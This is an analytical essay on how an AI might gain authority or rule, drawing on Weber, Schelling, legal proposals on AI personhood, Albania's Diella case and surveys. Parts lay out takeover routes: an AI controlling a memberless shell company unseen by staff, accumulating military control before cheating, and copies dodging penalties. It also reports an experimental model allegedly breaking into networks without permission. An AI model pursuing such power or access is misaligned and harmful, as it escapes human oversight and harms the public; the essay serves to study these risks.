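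AI may help a ruler replace supporters before it makes them unnecessary. Kaire argues that new sources of wealth let a leader bring in new allies and weaken the old elite. In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads a new commission that oversees science and technology, and the state has promoted AI firms that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Executives who owe their success to Xi could give him an alternative to the established elite. Kaire says we don't yet know how far this has gone.

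Carvalho imagines a much later stage, in which a family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots that grow the family's food and clean its house. A feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, but this family needs almost nobody. Since it sells nothing, the state has little to tax. Carvalho fears that such families would have no reason to care what happened to everyone else. They would also have less reason to care about the ruler, who could no longer keep them loyal if their robots supplied everything he used to give them.

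Under the loyalty formula, a ruler who replaces supporters with machines stops having to pay for loyalty only when he needs no supporters. Cutting the coalition from 500 to 10 reduces the bill from about 18 to about 10 a year. But cutting it from 10 to 1 saves almost nothing, because a rival who also needed only that one person could offer him the entire budget. The ruler would have to pay that last supporter about 10 a year, as much as the ten had shared.

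The cost could even rise as the number of supporters fell, if those who remained were specialists. Suppose the last ten were chip engineers and only twelve people alive could do their work. Any rival would probably have to keep them on, so they would risk little by changing sides, and keeping their loyalty would cost about 40.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. If a small elite controls what an AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain, the elite stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't share the elite's goals. If everyone else also has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict, they need the AI to share their goals much earlier.

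Supporters who expected to be replaced would also demand more pay. In the example with 10 supporters out of 1,000, suppose they trust the AI to pay them as long as it needs them, but each thinks he has a one-in-five chance every year of losing his job to a machine. If the rival does not plan to replace them, the AI would have to pay them about 28 in total instead of about 10. A human ruler who planned to replace them would have to pay the same amount.

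Human rulers have long created this kind of fear by purging their followers. The original theory assumes that a supporter's place is safe as long as the ruler survives. Zeilberger examines the opposite extreme, in which supporters are as unsure of their future under the ruler as they would be under his rival. The ruler must then match everything the rival offers, which in this example means spending all 100. Supporters who survive a purge can therefore gain from it, and Zeilberger suggests this is one reason they allow purges. The engineers left after a round of automation might likewise be able to ask for more.

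Stalin purged his party on a huge scale and still died in office. Zeilberger suggests that potential challengers in such cases may have been too weak to threaten the ruler. An AI or a human ruler with good enough surveillance might similarly keep supporters while paying them little, by finding rivals before they could make anyone an offer.

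## Which of Weber's kinds of authority an AI could hold

Supporters who believe a ruler has a right to command will serve for less pay than those who don't, so legitimacy would save an AI money. Weber thought this belief could rest on rules, custom or devotion to an exceptional person. Each basis requires different things of the ruler, and an AI would meet some of these requirements more easily than others.

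### Holding an office

Software resembles Weber's ideal official in some ways. This official applies general rules without regard to the person in front of him, doesn't own his post, and works under strict supervision. But people obey an official because the rules put him in his post, so an AI would first need a valid appointment. Albania's government appeared to make such an appointment in September 2025.

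In 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI called Diella to his new cabinet to fight corruption. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it appeared as a woman in folk costume (AP, 2025). Rama promised that public tenders, in which firms compete for government contracts, would become "100% incorruptible", according to Vox News' *What happens to responsibility when power has no human face?* (2025). But he described a more modest job for Diella, which would eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders (bne IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*).

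A presidential decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister, Diella. Periskopi's *Diella talks in the vault* reproduces part of Diella's first speech to parliament, which claimed that the constitution is about duty and transparency rather than flesh and blood. But according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, Diella spoke in Rama's speaking time, which a minister with its own office wouldn't have needed. According to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*, Rama also joked that Diella was "my daughter" and praised its loyalty. In Weber's account, traditional rulers staff their governments with relatives and dependants because such people are loyal to them personally rather than to the rules.

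Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that had built Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Tirana Times reported that the case led to measures against eight people, including house arrest for the agency's director and her deputy. The case also led to orders to seize more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash. The former director was still under investigation in October 2026, and prosecutors suspect that the criteria for some tenders favoured particular companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

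If that is what happened, an AI that nobody could bribe would not have helped much, because it would still have chosen the favoured firm if a bribed official had written the criteria to suit it. It is hard to tell whether Diella has reduced corruption. Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* says Diella's effect can't be measured because its purpose is to prevent corruption rather than detect it. The same article quotes experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations who credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, which is hard to reconcile with reports that it had not yet started work on tenders.

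### What the Albanian court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given Rama a responsibility that had no basis in the constitution or the law. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request.

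Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reports the court's statement that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible and accountable for them. The judges then considered three possible grounds for reviewing the decrees and found that none applied. The court can review general rules, but the disputed wording affected only Rama. It can settle disputes between branches of the state, but the members of parliament weren't a party to one. It can also check whether a minister is eligible for office, but it found that there was no minister whose eligibility it could check.

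The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it described Diella as a program without legal capacity and as an instrument for processing data on public procurement. It said Diella was not a ministry either, because it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

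Rama and his opponents can both cite this decision. The decrees stand and Rama may go on calling Diella a minister, but the court denied that any such minister exists. His opponents lost largely because the title came with no powers, so the decrees did less than they had feared and less than Rama had advertised.

Diella therefore has no legal-rational authority, and any authority in the arrangement belongs to Rama, a human who uses an AI. The ruling wouldn't stop Diella from gaining influence. If officials approved every ranking of bids it produced, Diella would in effect make the choices, even though the officials held the legal power. Albania could also change its constitution to let an AI hold office. Legal-rational authority depends on the rules a country has adopted, and nothing in Weber's definition rules out such a change.

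Some countries would have to change their laws a great deal to give an AI legal authority. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that German constitutional law allows only officials to exercise state power, and that each official must be appointed through a chain that leads back through the government and parliament to the voters. An AI that a ministry bought from a supplier would be outside this chain. German law sometimes lets private bodies exercise delegated powers, for example because of their superior expertise. An AI company might qualify, but then the company would hold the power, not the AI.

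It is uncertain how much people would mind a break in the chain. In an experiment by Engel and two colleagues, participants earned money from a tedious task and owed 30 percent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay for a say in which ones received it. The more influence they had, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most of them expected other participants to choose recipients they liked too, so Engel concludes they wanted influence mainly for its results. People who think this way might accept an unelected AI that gave them what they wanted. They might also feel differently about giving up a vote than about giving up a say over a donation.

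### Companies without people

An AI that can't hold public office might still try to run a company, but the law makes this difficult too. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human, and Britain requires each company to have at least one human director. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying AI legal personhood, without which it can't own property or make contracts in its own name.

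In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way round this that uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American type of company whose owners are called members. A person sets up an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular AI decides. The person transfers property to the company and then resigns. The company now has no members but can still own things, sign contracts and sue. Under a model law that several states have followed, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, and that two companies that owned each other might avoid the problem.

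Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied that courts would be unlikely to read the law this way. Legislators wrote it for companies with people behind them, and it makes little sense to enforce an agreement among members when there aren't any. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took Bayern's idea more seriously. States and countries compete for registration fees, so one might tolerate such companies even if the others refused. Many registers also don't record who really controls a company, so the authorities might not notice.

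An AI could use a shell company to give orders through paperwork, much as Philip II did. Like the clerks in Castile, employees usually follow instructions that come from the right office, and they might work for years without learning that no human had the final say. This authority would be real, but it would belong to the human managers the employees imagined, and they might stop accepting it if they discovered that an AI was in charge.

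A few companies have announced AI board members. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, said that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. The firm treated VITAL as an observer whose analysis the human directors would consult before investing, and it was not legally a director. In 2024 International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi gave an AI called Aiden Insight an observer's seat without a vote. The following year Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced an AI board member that would have a vote. But one vote among several decides a matter only when the human members are split, and the state that owns the fund can take the seat away.

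### Speaking for a tradition

Traditional authority seems hard for a new technology to gain. People obey a chief because he holds a position established by custom, usually through birth or a customary way of choosing successors. An AI has no ancestors from whom to inherit such a position, but it could speak for a tradition that people already revere.

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American group that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched an AI character called Father Justin, dressed as a priest. It told users that it was a real priest and offered one of them absolution. Within days the group removed its title and clerical clothes. More knowledge of Catholic doctrine could not have made the software a priest, because the Church holds that only an ordained man can absolve sins.

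Learning matters more for rabbis and Muslim jurists, whose standing depends heavily on their mastery of texts. An AI with access to every commentary might do well by that measure, but recognised teachers have usually conferred this standing, and they could refuse to grant it to a machine.

An AI might instead shape a tradition by advising its human leaders. Weber noted that traditional rulers can't openly make new law, so they present a new rule as an old one that someone wise has rediscovered. An AI that could search centuries of rulings would nearly always find a precedent. The elder who consulted it would keep his authority, but the AI might eventually decide what the custom was.

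An AI can also speak as a dead leader. In January 2024, an event in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu featured an AI likeness of M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister who had died in 2018. The likeness praised the leadership of his son, M. K. Stalin, who was then chief minister. Any authority the performance gave went to the son. Whoever controls such a likeness decides what it says, and rival heirs could each make their own. The AI itself would hold traditional authority only if people followed the likeness against the wishes of the living heirs.

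An AI could eventually gain traditional authority. People might accept its rulings on boundary disputes because their village had taken such disputes to the same system since their grandparents' time. But this would take decades, and developers now replace their models much sooner than that.

### Devotion that a leader has to keep earning

An AI seems more able to hold charismatic authority, because followers create this authority by recognising a leader as exceptional, and Weber's definition doesn't require the leader to be human. Some people have already become devoted to AI systems.

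A charismatic leader must keep proving himself, which would be difficult for an AI. It can impress millions of people in a day, but it can also make a foolish mistake in front of any of them, and even its successes may stop seeming special. Weber contrasted charisma with everyday routine, and it is hard to revere an AI as unique when people around you use it for ordinary tasks such as writing letters to the council.

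Each follower might believe that the AI had a special bond with him. That could give it a strong hold over many people separately, but a charismatic ruler also needs followers who recognise one another and act together. An AI that talked to all of them might be able to organise this, as long as they didn't object when they learned that it had claimed a special bond with thousands of others.

Charismatic movements also face a crisis when the leader dies. Weber thought they usually survive by turning the leader's personal authority into a custom or an office that someone else can take over. An AI's followers could face the same crisis whenever its developer replaced the model. The new version might have the same name and remember their conversations, but the followers would have to decide whether it was still the leader they had followed. The developer could also change the AI's character or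 withdraw it from sale, so the developer would hold much of the power that the followers think the AI has.

### A separate authority of computers

Some scholars think machines have a kind of authority that Weber's three types don't fully describe. *Computational Authority in Platform Society* (Airoldi, 2023) distinguishes two ways AI systems have power over people. One is "opaque coercion", as when a bank refuses someone a loan because of a credit score calculated by a system, whether or not the applicant knows about the system or believes in it. The other is "computational authority", in which people know they are dealing with a machine and choose to accept what it tells them, as when a surgeon follows an AI's recommendation to operate. Airoldi treats these as two ends of a scale. The loan applicant, like the small banks in Weber's example, is subject to power without recognising an authority,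 as the surgeon does.

Computational authority rests on the belief that calculation is objective and doesn't make mistakes. It resembles legal-rational authority, because people have long thought impersonal procedures fairer than one person's discretion. But citizens can look up the rule an official applied and argue that he got it wrong. With machine learning, the rules may be secret, and even experts may be unable to interpret them. Airoldi also draws on work by Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford, who found that people describe AI as magical when it works well. When it fails in harmful or silly ways, they may lose faith in it. So computational authority looks more like a mixture of Weber's legal-rational and charismatic types than a fourth type, because it is impersonal but depends on continued success.

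The belief that AI is neutral is also mistaken. Engel and two colleagues gave four language models three dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. All four were more willing than human participants to pull a lever that diverted a trolley towards one person. When saving the five meant pushing somebody off a bridge or giving up a patient who would otherwise live, Claude was very reluctant, while the other three were quite willing. Telling the models which moral principles to follow changed Gemini's answers considerably and Llama's hardly at all. A government that switched AI suppliers could therefore change a policy without announcing it, and citizens who thought the AI was neutral might not notice. Engel argues that AI can make a government more legitimate by helping it solve problems, or less legitimate if people object to how it does so, but he doesn't propose a new type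 of authority.

There is also an older explanation of why a surgeon might defer to an AI. The sociologist Talcott Parsons, who edited the English edition of Weber's book, complained that Weber had confused the authority of an office with the authority of technical competence. Patients follow a doctor's orders although he can't compel them to. If the surgeon defers to an AI because of its competence, the AI has a kind of authority that existed before computers and that Weber's scheme left out.

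Weggemans's philosophy dissertation *Computer says no* (Leiden University, 2025) defines "digital authority" as a technology's capacity to produce output that people accept, or act as if they accept, out of trust and respect. On this view, authority exists only while somebody accepts it, and it depends on the setting and on what people have learned to respect. In experiments from the 1970s, for example, pedestrians obeyed a researcher's assistant much more often when he wore a police-style uniform than when he wore ordinary clothes. An AI's advice may gain authority in a similar way when a hospital displays it on an official screen.

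Weggemans also argues that people who recognise an authority accept what it tells them because of who is speaking, without first judging the content. This matches Weber's idea of domination and gives a stricter test than Airoldi's example does. A surgeon obeys the AI if she would have followed any recommendation it made, but not if she read its reasons and was persuaded by them.

The Romans had separate words for two things that an AI might have. *Potestas* was a magistrate's legal power to give orders, and *auctoritas* was the standing that made people listen. The Senate had no legal power to command, but the historian Theodor Mommsen described its advice as advice "one may not safely ignore". The Albanian court's ruling denies Diella *potestas*, but no court can forbid people to take an AI's advice. The emperor Augustus claimed that he had no more official power than his colleagues and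 surpassed them only in *auctoritas*. He also controlled most of the Roman army, so his example doesn't show how much power respect alone would have given him. The Senate, which had *auctoritas* but no army, lost its influence to the emperors.

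## Whether trust requires someone who can be punished

An AI whose supporters doubt its promises has to pay them more, so it would gain a good deal by making those promises believable. People and companies often make their promises believable by giving others a way to hurt them if they cheat. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) noted that textbooks list two legal privileges of corporations, the right to sue and the "right" to be sued, and asked who would want the second. He answered that a company needs it to borrow money or sign contracts, because people who might lose by dealing with the company want to be able to take it to court.

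Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that she will inform on him. She would gladly promise not to, but nothing would make her keep the promise once she was free. Schelling suggests that she confess to something that would expose her to blackmail, or do such a thing in front of the kidnapper if she has nothing to confess. He could then believe her promise because he could reveal her secret if she broke it. An AI that sincerely meant to keep its word could have the prisoner's problem, since sincerity is hard to prove and its partner may have no way to punish it.

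### When a promise is worth keeping

Many agreements hold, Schelling observed, only because a cheat would lose future deals worth more than the immediate gain. A penalty adds to that loss. A self-interested party will therefore keep a promise if

G < dV/(1 − d) + pF.

Here G is the gain from cheating, and V is the value of each later period of dealings. As in the formula for a ruler's supporters, d is the factor by which each period of delay multiplies a payment's value. F is the penalty, and p is the chance that the authorities detect the cheating and impose the penalty.

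Suppose an AI supplier could gain 100 by keeping a customer's deposit and delivering nothing. Its dealings with the customer are worth 10 a period and the discount factor d is 0.9, so the future dealings it would lose are worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 90. That is less than 100, so the supplier gains by breaking its promise. A penalty of 50 with a 40 percent chance of detection adds an expected loss of 20, which brings the total to 110 and makes keeping the promise worth more than breaking it.

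The 20 disappears if the supplier has nothing to pay with. Schelling mentions that a contractor with no assets may be unable to make a bargain in a country that doesn't imprison debtors. An AI that owns nothing is in the same position, and a model that its maker will soon replace is in a worse one. If the model has an even chance each period of being gone by the next, d might be 0.5, and the 90 shrinks to 10. The penalty would then have to exceed 225, at the same chance of detection, to keep the model honest.

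These figures assume that the customer always notices the cheating, even if the authorities don't. A missing delivery is easy to notice, but bad advice often isn't. If the customer also had only a 40 percent chance of finding out, the future dealings at risk would be worth 36 instead of 90, and the promise would fail even with the penalty.

Schelling's remedy for weak penalties is to divide a deal into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, each may be tempted to let the other give first and then keep his own money. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment. Similarly, a customer could deal even with the model that was about to be replaced, as long as the customer never had more than 8 at stake and the dealings were still worth 10 a period to the model.

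This works less well for handing over power. A president could give an AI control of one regiment at a time, but eventually one more regiment would make the AI stronger than the rest of the army. From then on it might gain far more by cheating than by waiting for the next regiment.

### What anyone could take from an AI

People could take away an AI's access to computers and data, erase its memory, retrain it to have different goals or turn it off. These measures would deter the AI only if it minded them and could avoid them by behaving well. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening an AI with a penalty adds nothing if it already expects its owner to turn it off or reprogram it, much as a fine means little to someone already sentenced to death.

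Turning an AI off would still stop it from doing more harm, but only if people notice the danger in time and are still able to turn it off. A deterrent is meant to influence what the AI does when nobody is watching.

An AI might also have a reputation to lose, but it isn't obvious whether that reputation would belong to a copy, a model or a brand. Suppose a thousand copies of one model are negotiating with suppliers, and one of them cheats. If the suppliers blame only that copy, it loses very little, because it may stop running when the negotiation ends. But they have good reason to blame the model, because the copies all have the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and would probably cheat in the same situation. A copy that cheats then puts the business of all thousand at risk. That risk would matter to copies that share a goal in the world, but not to copies that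 each aim only to finish their own task.

Customers may keep buying under the same brand after the maker replaces one model with another, so the maker might value future dealings with them far more than the outgoing model does. A promise backed by the brand is the maker's promise, and customers can rely on it only as far as the maker can control the model.

### The maker as a stand-in

When an AI does harm today, people sue its maker. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states allege that these products encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Florida brought a similar case in June.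 Texas has also sued, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the suit names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company.

The eight suits also raise concerns about "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive people against their users' wishes, and Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states point to OpenAI's admissions about a break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes an experimental OpenAI model that allegedly got into several computer networks without permission in July 2026, ending with a days-long breach at Hugging Face. A coalition of 15 states contends that the model ran without adequate safeguards or oversight, and demanded that OpenAI account for what happened.

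A draft law in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. In a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, says it would include civil penalties so that safety "never depends on a company's promise". By Schelling's reasoning, the penalties would also make the company's promises easier to believe.

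Liability lets victims get compensation and gives the maker a reason to test and supervise its models. But the penalty falls on the maker, so it deters the AI only if the AI cares what happens to the maker. An AI working against its maker might even welcome a fine that left the company less money for supervision. The maker can still retrain the AI or turn it off, but it has to catch the AI first. In the example, the maker would bear the expected penalty of 20, while the AI would still be comparing a gain of 100 with future dealings worth 90, or only 10 if it was due for replacement.

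Compensation also has limits. A company can repay a customer who loses a deposit, but no company could compensate a country for losing its government to an AI, and the courts that would hear the claim might no longer exist.

A human who rules through AI gains if he breaks his promises, but he can also go to prison for it. If obedient machines have replaced the soldiers and police officers who might have arrested him, he no longer needs his supporters' consent, but those supporters, including his generals, have less reason to believe what he promises them.

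### Punishment with nobody to receive it

Some victims want punishment as well as compensation. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher, a legal philosopher, distinguishes who should pay for a harm from who deserves to suffer for it. A drunk driver who injures a pedestrian caused the injury and is to blame for it, so he pays compensation and goes to jail. If an autonomous robot injures the pedestrian, the robot caused the harm, but Danaher argues that it lacks the moral capacities needed to be blameworthy. Its makers may not be blameworthy either, if they had little control over what it did and were neither reckless nor grossly negligent.

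Danaher thinks the law can solve the problem of compensation. A victim may be unable to show that the maker should have foreseen what a learning system would do, but strict liability doesn't require him to show this. A social insurance fund could also pay him. The desire for punishment is harder to satisfy. Danaher expects people to keep looking for a culprit who deserves to suffer even when there isn't one, and he calls this mismatch the retribution gap.

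Danaher's evidence concerns how people treat each other. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's rules even when they lose something by it. Studies by Carlsmith and Darley found that people base punishments on how serious the wrong was and how much the wrongdoer was to blame, rather than on what would prevent further crimes. Danaher adds that people readily see intentions behind events that nobody intended, so they may well treat a robot as a wrongdoer.

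Gabriel Lima and colleagues tested this for machines in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), which reports two studies with 3,559 participants. People wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not think the agents had mental states. But they doubted that the punishment would deter anyone or give the agent what it deserved, and they were unwilling to let the agents own assets, which they would need to pay a fine. The cases were imagined, and people who had actually lost money or a relative might answer differently.

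The retribution gap could make people reluctant to accept an AI in power even if it rarely made mistakes, because each serious mistake would leave victims with nobody to hold to account. Victims might also blame someone who didn't deserve it. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's warning that if we hold officers responsible for what the autonomous weapons they deploy do, we will sometimes blame them for actions they could not control. A minister who signed an AI's decisions could be in a similar position, although he would at least have chosen to sign.

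### Letting AIs own property and be sued

Salib and Goldstein want courts to be able to penalise the AI itself. They propose giving AIs the rights to trade, own property and sue as a way to keep the peace, but these rights would also give an AI something to lose. A court could fine it in proportion to the offence or ban it from certain kinds of business, just as a dishonest lawyer can lose their licence.

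Creditors would also need to know that nobody else could take the AI's assets first. Salib and Goldstein cite early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition seized everything its victims owned. Foreign merchants couldn't recover loans to people it had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. An AI whose owner could empty its account or delete it overnight would have the same difficulty finding partners.

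In Salib and Goldstein's model, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to either side and each honest trade is worth 3, so peace is worth more after 1,667 trades. This ignores discounting, which they say would in general just mean that more trades were needed. But with enough discounting, no number of trades is enough. If there was one trade a year and the AI valued each year's trade at 90% of the previous year's, an endless series of trades would be worth only 30. The AI would need about 167 trades a year for their total value to reach 5,000, or about 833 if it valued each year's trades at 50% of the previous year's. The proposal therefore works best for an AI that trades often and expects to last. A right to sue anyone who destroyed it would give it more reason to expect to last.

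Salib and Goldstein would withhold from AIs the right to improve themselves, a broad right to privacy and the right to copy themselves freely. Copies that worked together could upset the balance that keeps the peace. Unlimited copying would also make penalties easier to escape, because an AI that expected to lose a lawsuit could pass its money to a copy and arrive in court with nothing, like Schelling's contractor.

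The usual rule of matching damages to harm would not work well either, because an AI that secretly bought weapons might not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much the offence helped the AI towards becoming too powerful to govern. They accept that their scheme fails once an AI has reached that point, since it could attack people and lose little, and might gain nothing from trading with them. This is a serious limit for an AI that wants to rule, because a court makes a trader's promises believable only if the trader can't overpower it, and an AI that controlled the country would control its courts.

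Later proposals have related problems. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs ownership of their weights and of the computing power they need to exist, and would make these rights as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. That would reassure an AI that feared deletion, but a court couldn't take what the AI probably values most, so the AI couldn't offer it as security for a promise. *Against Coercion* also leaves open how to tell AIs apart when they can copy themselves, and without an answer a court wouldn't know which copy owed a debt.

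*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) would reserve legal identity for systems that can reason, act autonomously, keep a persistent identity, and make and keep promises. It suggests that the more an AI sees itself as a being that keeps its commitments, the more reliably it may keep them. Penalties would matter less to such an AI. But an AI planning to cheat could describe itself the same way, so its partners would still have to tell the two apart.

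Rights could also make a dangerous AI harder to remove. Car makers can recall a defective model, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that if AIs were persons with fundamental rights, a recall would have to respect those rights. It proposes that courts weigh the AI's rights against other people's, as they do when laws against hate speech limit free speech. Courts can do this carefully when they have months to decide, but they might have only a few hours if an AI were copying itself across the internet.

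### Trusting what nobody can punish

People trust many things they can't punish. A blind man relies on his guide dog to cross a busy road, although he couldn't hold it legally responsible for an accident. According to Schelling, people need promises only when an agreement leaves someone with an incentive to cheat. A calculator gains nothing from a wrong answer, and a guide dog has wants of its own but would satisfy none of them by leading its owner into traffic. An AI with no goals beyond its task would be trustworthy in the same way, as long as it was competent, but people can't yet be sure whether an AI has other goals.

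People also do business without courts. Philip II's bankers couldn't sue him, so they refused to lend. Salib and Goldstein discuss the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's finding that neighbours in close-knit communities settle most disputes through informal rules and concern for their reputations. A neighbour who cheats loses the others' help. These cases show that trust doesn't require judges, but in both of them a cheat still has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein doubt that informal rules would be enough in an economy where huge numbers of AIs and people dealt with strangers.

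Another way to manage without penalties is to make cheating impossible or pointless. Schelling suggests that two countries agreeing not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless. A customer can likewise hold back payment until he has checked an AI's work, and keep the AI out of his bank account. These precautions make it safe to deal with an AI he doesn't trust, but only by denying it power. Someone who gave an AI command of an army would be giving it the means to cheat.

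That leaves trust in character. Parents leave a baby with its grandmother for the weekend without considering what a court could do to her. They have known her for years, including times when she could have behaved badly and didn't, and they understand why a grandmother would care about the child. An AI can build a long record too, but people know much less about why it behaves well. If researchers learned to read an AI's goals reliably from its internal workings, people could trust a well-meaning one without being able to punish it.

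## Whether people would let a competent AI decide

People might accept an AI that does its job well, even if nobody can punish it or read its goals. Harari's investor follows the AI adviser because it gives better advice, and citizens might accept an AI government for the same reason. In surveys, more than a third of people say AI could make better decisions for them than their politicians do, but hardly anyone wants AI to make those decisions.

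### What people tell surveys

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation, runs repeated online surveys in which people answer questions about AI and vote on each other's answers. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 58 percent trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* adds that people trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than their chatbots.

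In its ninth round, in 2026, CIP asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7 percent chose an AI that decides on their behalf, while 49.7 percent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues but leaves the decision to them. Yet 36.6 percent agreed that AI could decide better than their elected representatives, almost the same share as before.

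These answers are more consistent than they seem. Many people think poorly of elected representatives, so preferring a chatbot to them is only a weak endorsement of the chatbot. The question about community decisions also gave people the option of deciding for themselves, and most didn't want anyone else to decide for them. Only 8.4 percent chose a human who would decide on their behalf, and even fewer chose the AI.

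People also risk little by trusting a chatbot they can ignore. Someone who asks one about a rash can still see a doctor, but someone who loses a planning dispute before an AI has to accept the result. Many people in the ninth round wanted more influence than they had, and 48.7 percent said that one of the main things keeping them out of community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. An AI that decided for them would leave them with even less influence.

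People were more willing to give up parts of the process. About 31 percent would be comfortable with an AI that generated their arguments, 27 percent with one that represented those arguments, and 9.5 percent with one that went to a meeting in their place. Given a choice between a longer meeting in person and an AI that quickly reached an answer by applying existing rules, a third preferred the AI. That is about nine times as many as chose an AI to decide on their behalf, although the AI produces the decision in both cases. The wording probably matters a great deal. People who would refuse to be ruled by an AI may accept one that saves them a long meeting, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence in this way.

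People also distinguish a chatbot from the company that makes it. In the seven earlier rounds, 55 percent trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 percent trusted AI companies. A company that governed through a popular chatbot might therefore get more cooperation than it would in its own name, even though it controlled the chatbot. The people who ran the company would benefit, and the AI might have no power at all.

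### Who answers, and how the answers have changed

CIP recruits its participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the ninth round 67 percent of them were under 35, and they were more urban and more used to the internet than most people. CIP warns that the survey isn't a nationally representative poll.

People who join online exercises like CIP's may like AI more than the general public does. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) compared Americans in a similar exercise with those in a Pew Research Center survey. In the exercise, 31 percent were more excited than concerned about AI, against 10 percent in Pew's survey. Excited participants were also much more likely to support the policy being discussed, which was about medical advice from AI. The comparison suggests that the exercise could have overstated support by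 as much as 10 percent. If CIP's participants lean the same way, fewer than 58 percent of the general public may trust chatbots more than politicians. The 3.7 percent figure would probably be lower too, so the general public may be even less willing than CIP's participants to let an AI decide.

Support for AI is lower in surveys whose samples match the national population. For *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked people in Britain and Japan in November 2024 how much they supported using AI in parliament, either to help members of parliament (MPs) make better decisions or to make decisions instead of politicians. People rated each use from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support). Support for helping MPs averaged 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan. Support for making decisions instead of politicians averaged 1.40 in Britain and 2.21 in Japan. Nearly four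 in five people in Britain gave this second use the lowest score.

Pickering and colleagues found that in both countries, people who trusted the government more were more willing to let AI help MPs. In Japan, they were also more willing to let it decide. The effects were small, with each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale adding at most a tenth of a point of support. People's feelings about AI itself mattered more. Still, these results give little reason to expect that an AI would gain support from public disgust with politicians, because people who distrust a government may also distrust the machines it brings in.

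An earlier survey found much more support for AI. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* recounts that in 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain found 51 percent of Europeans in favor of replacing at least some politicians with AI. More than 75 percent of Chinese respondents agreed, along with 40 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Britons. Few respondents could have used anything like today's chatbots. The question was also easy to say yes to, since most voters can think of some politicians they would like to replace. So the later British figures don't show that support collapsed in three years.

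In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and asked about 1,500 others the same questions in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18 to 26 percent. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations they asked about.

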